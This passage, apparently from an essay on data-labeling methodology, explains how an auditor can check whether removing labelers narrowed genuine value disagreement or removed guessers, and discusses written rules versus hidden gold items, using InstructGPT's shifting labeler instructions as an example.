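After a round of removals, the auditor can compare the label distribution on shared items with and without the removed labelers, provided she kept their labels and marked them as excluded. If the distribution hardly changes, the removals probably didn't narrow it much on those items.

If labels become more uniform after an audit removes labelers, the person running the campaign can't tell from the overall figures whether the audit removed people who disagreed or people who were guessing. Suppose it removes a fifth of the pool. If those people were all from group B, the share of labels for group A's preferred answer rises from 78% to 90%. If they were all guessing, it rises from 82% to 90%.

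The removed labelers' own answers are much more informative:

| Labelers | Choose the gold answer on clear items | Choose group A's answer on contested items |
|---|---|---|
| Those who stayed | 90% | 90% |
| Removed, were guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Removed, held different values | 90% | 30% |

A few dozen answers of each kind from the removed group are enough to distinguish these patterns. If the group did well on clear items and differed mainly on contested ones, the auditor should invite the labelers back, restore their labels and retire the gold items they failed. Groups often contain both guessers and dissenters, so she should look at individual records too.

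The comparison misses people who left voluntarily or learned to imitate the researchers. To check for the effect of departures, the auditor can include departed labelers' earlier work in the calculation. To check for imitation, she can have labelers repeat old contested comparisons and see whether their choices have moved toward the researchers' answers. Persuasion or clearer instructions might also explain the change, so she should ask the labelers why they changed their minds.

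### When labelers should agree

Uniformity is a reasonable goal when labelers are applying a written rule. If a rule forbids summaries from adding facts missing from the original, a labeler who likes an invented detail should still mark the summary down, because the developer wants to know whether it breaks the rule. The same is true of a rule about dangerous instructions, even if some labelers would personally allow more.

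A written rule also narrows the range of acceptable judgments, but labelers can object to it, and outsiders can criticize it if the developer publishes it. A hidden gold item based on a researcher's values enforces a rule that nobody has written down, and a labeler who fails the item may never learn what the rule was.

Rules can also change during a project, and a gold answer that was right under one version may be wrong under the next. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, then to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose one response to a risky request is thorough and the other is cautious. A labeler could correctly prefer the thorough response under the first instruction and the cautious one under the second, but an auditor using the old gold answers would mark the second choice wrong.

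The same instructions show how hard it is to separate rules from preferences. One rule is that the model should not assume "football" means American football, and an auditor can test whether labelers apply it with gold items. For borderline cases, labelers are supposed to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. Careful labelers can disagree on that question, so the auditor should check their judgments with hidden repeats and written reasons instead of a gold answer.
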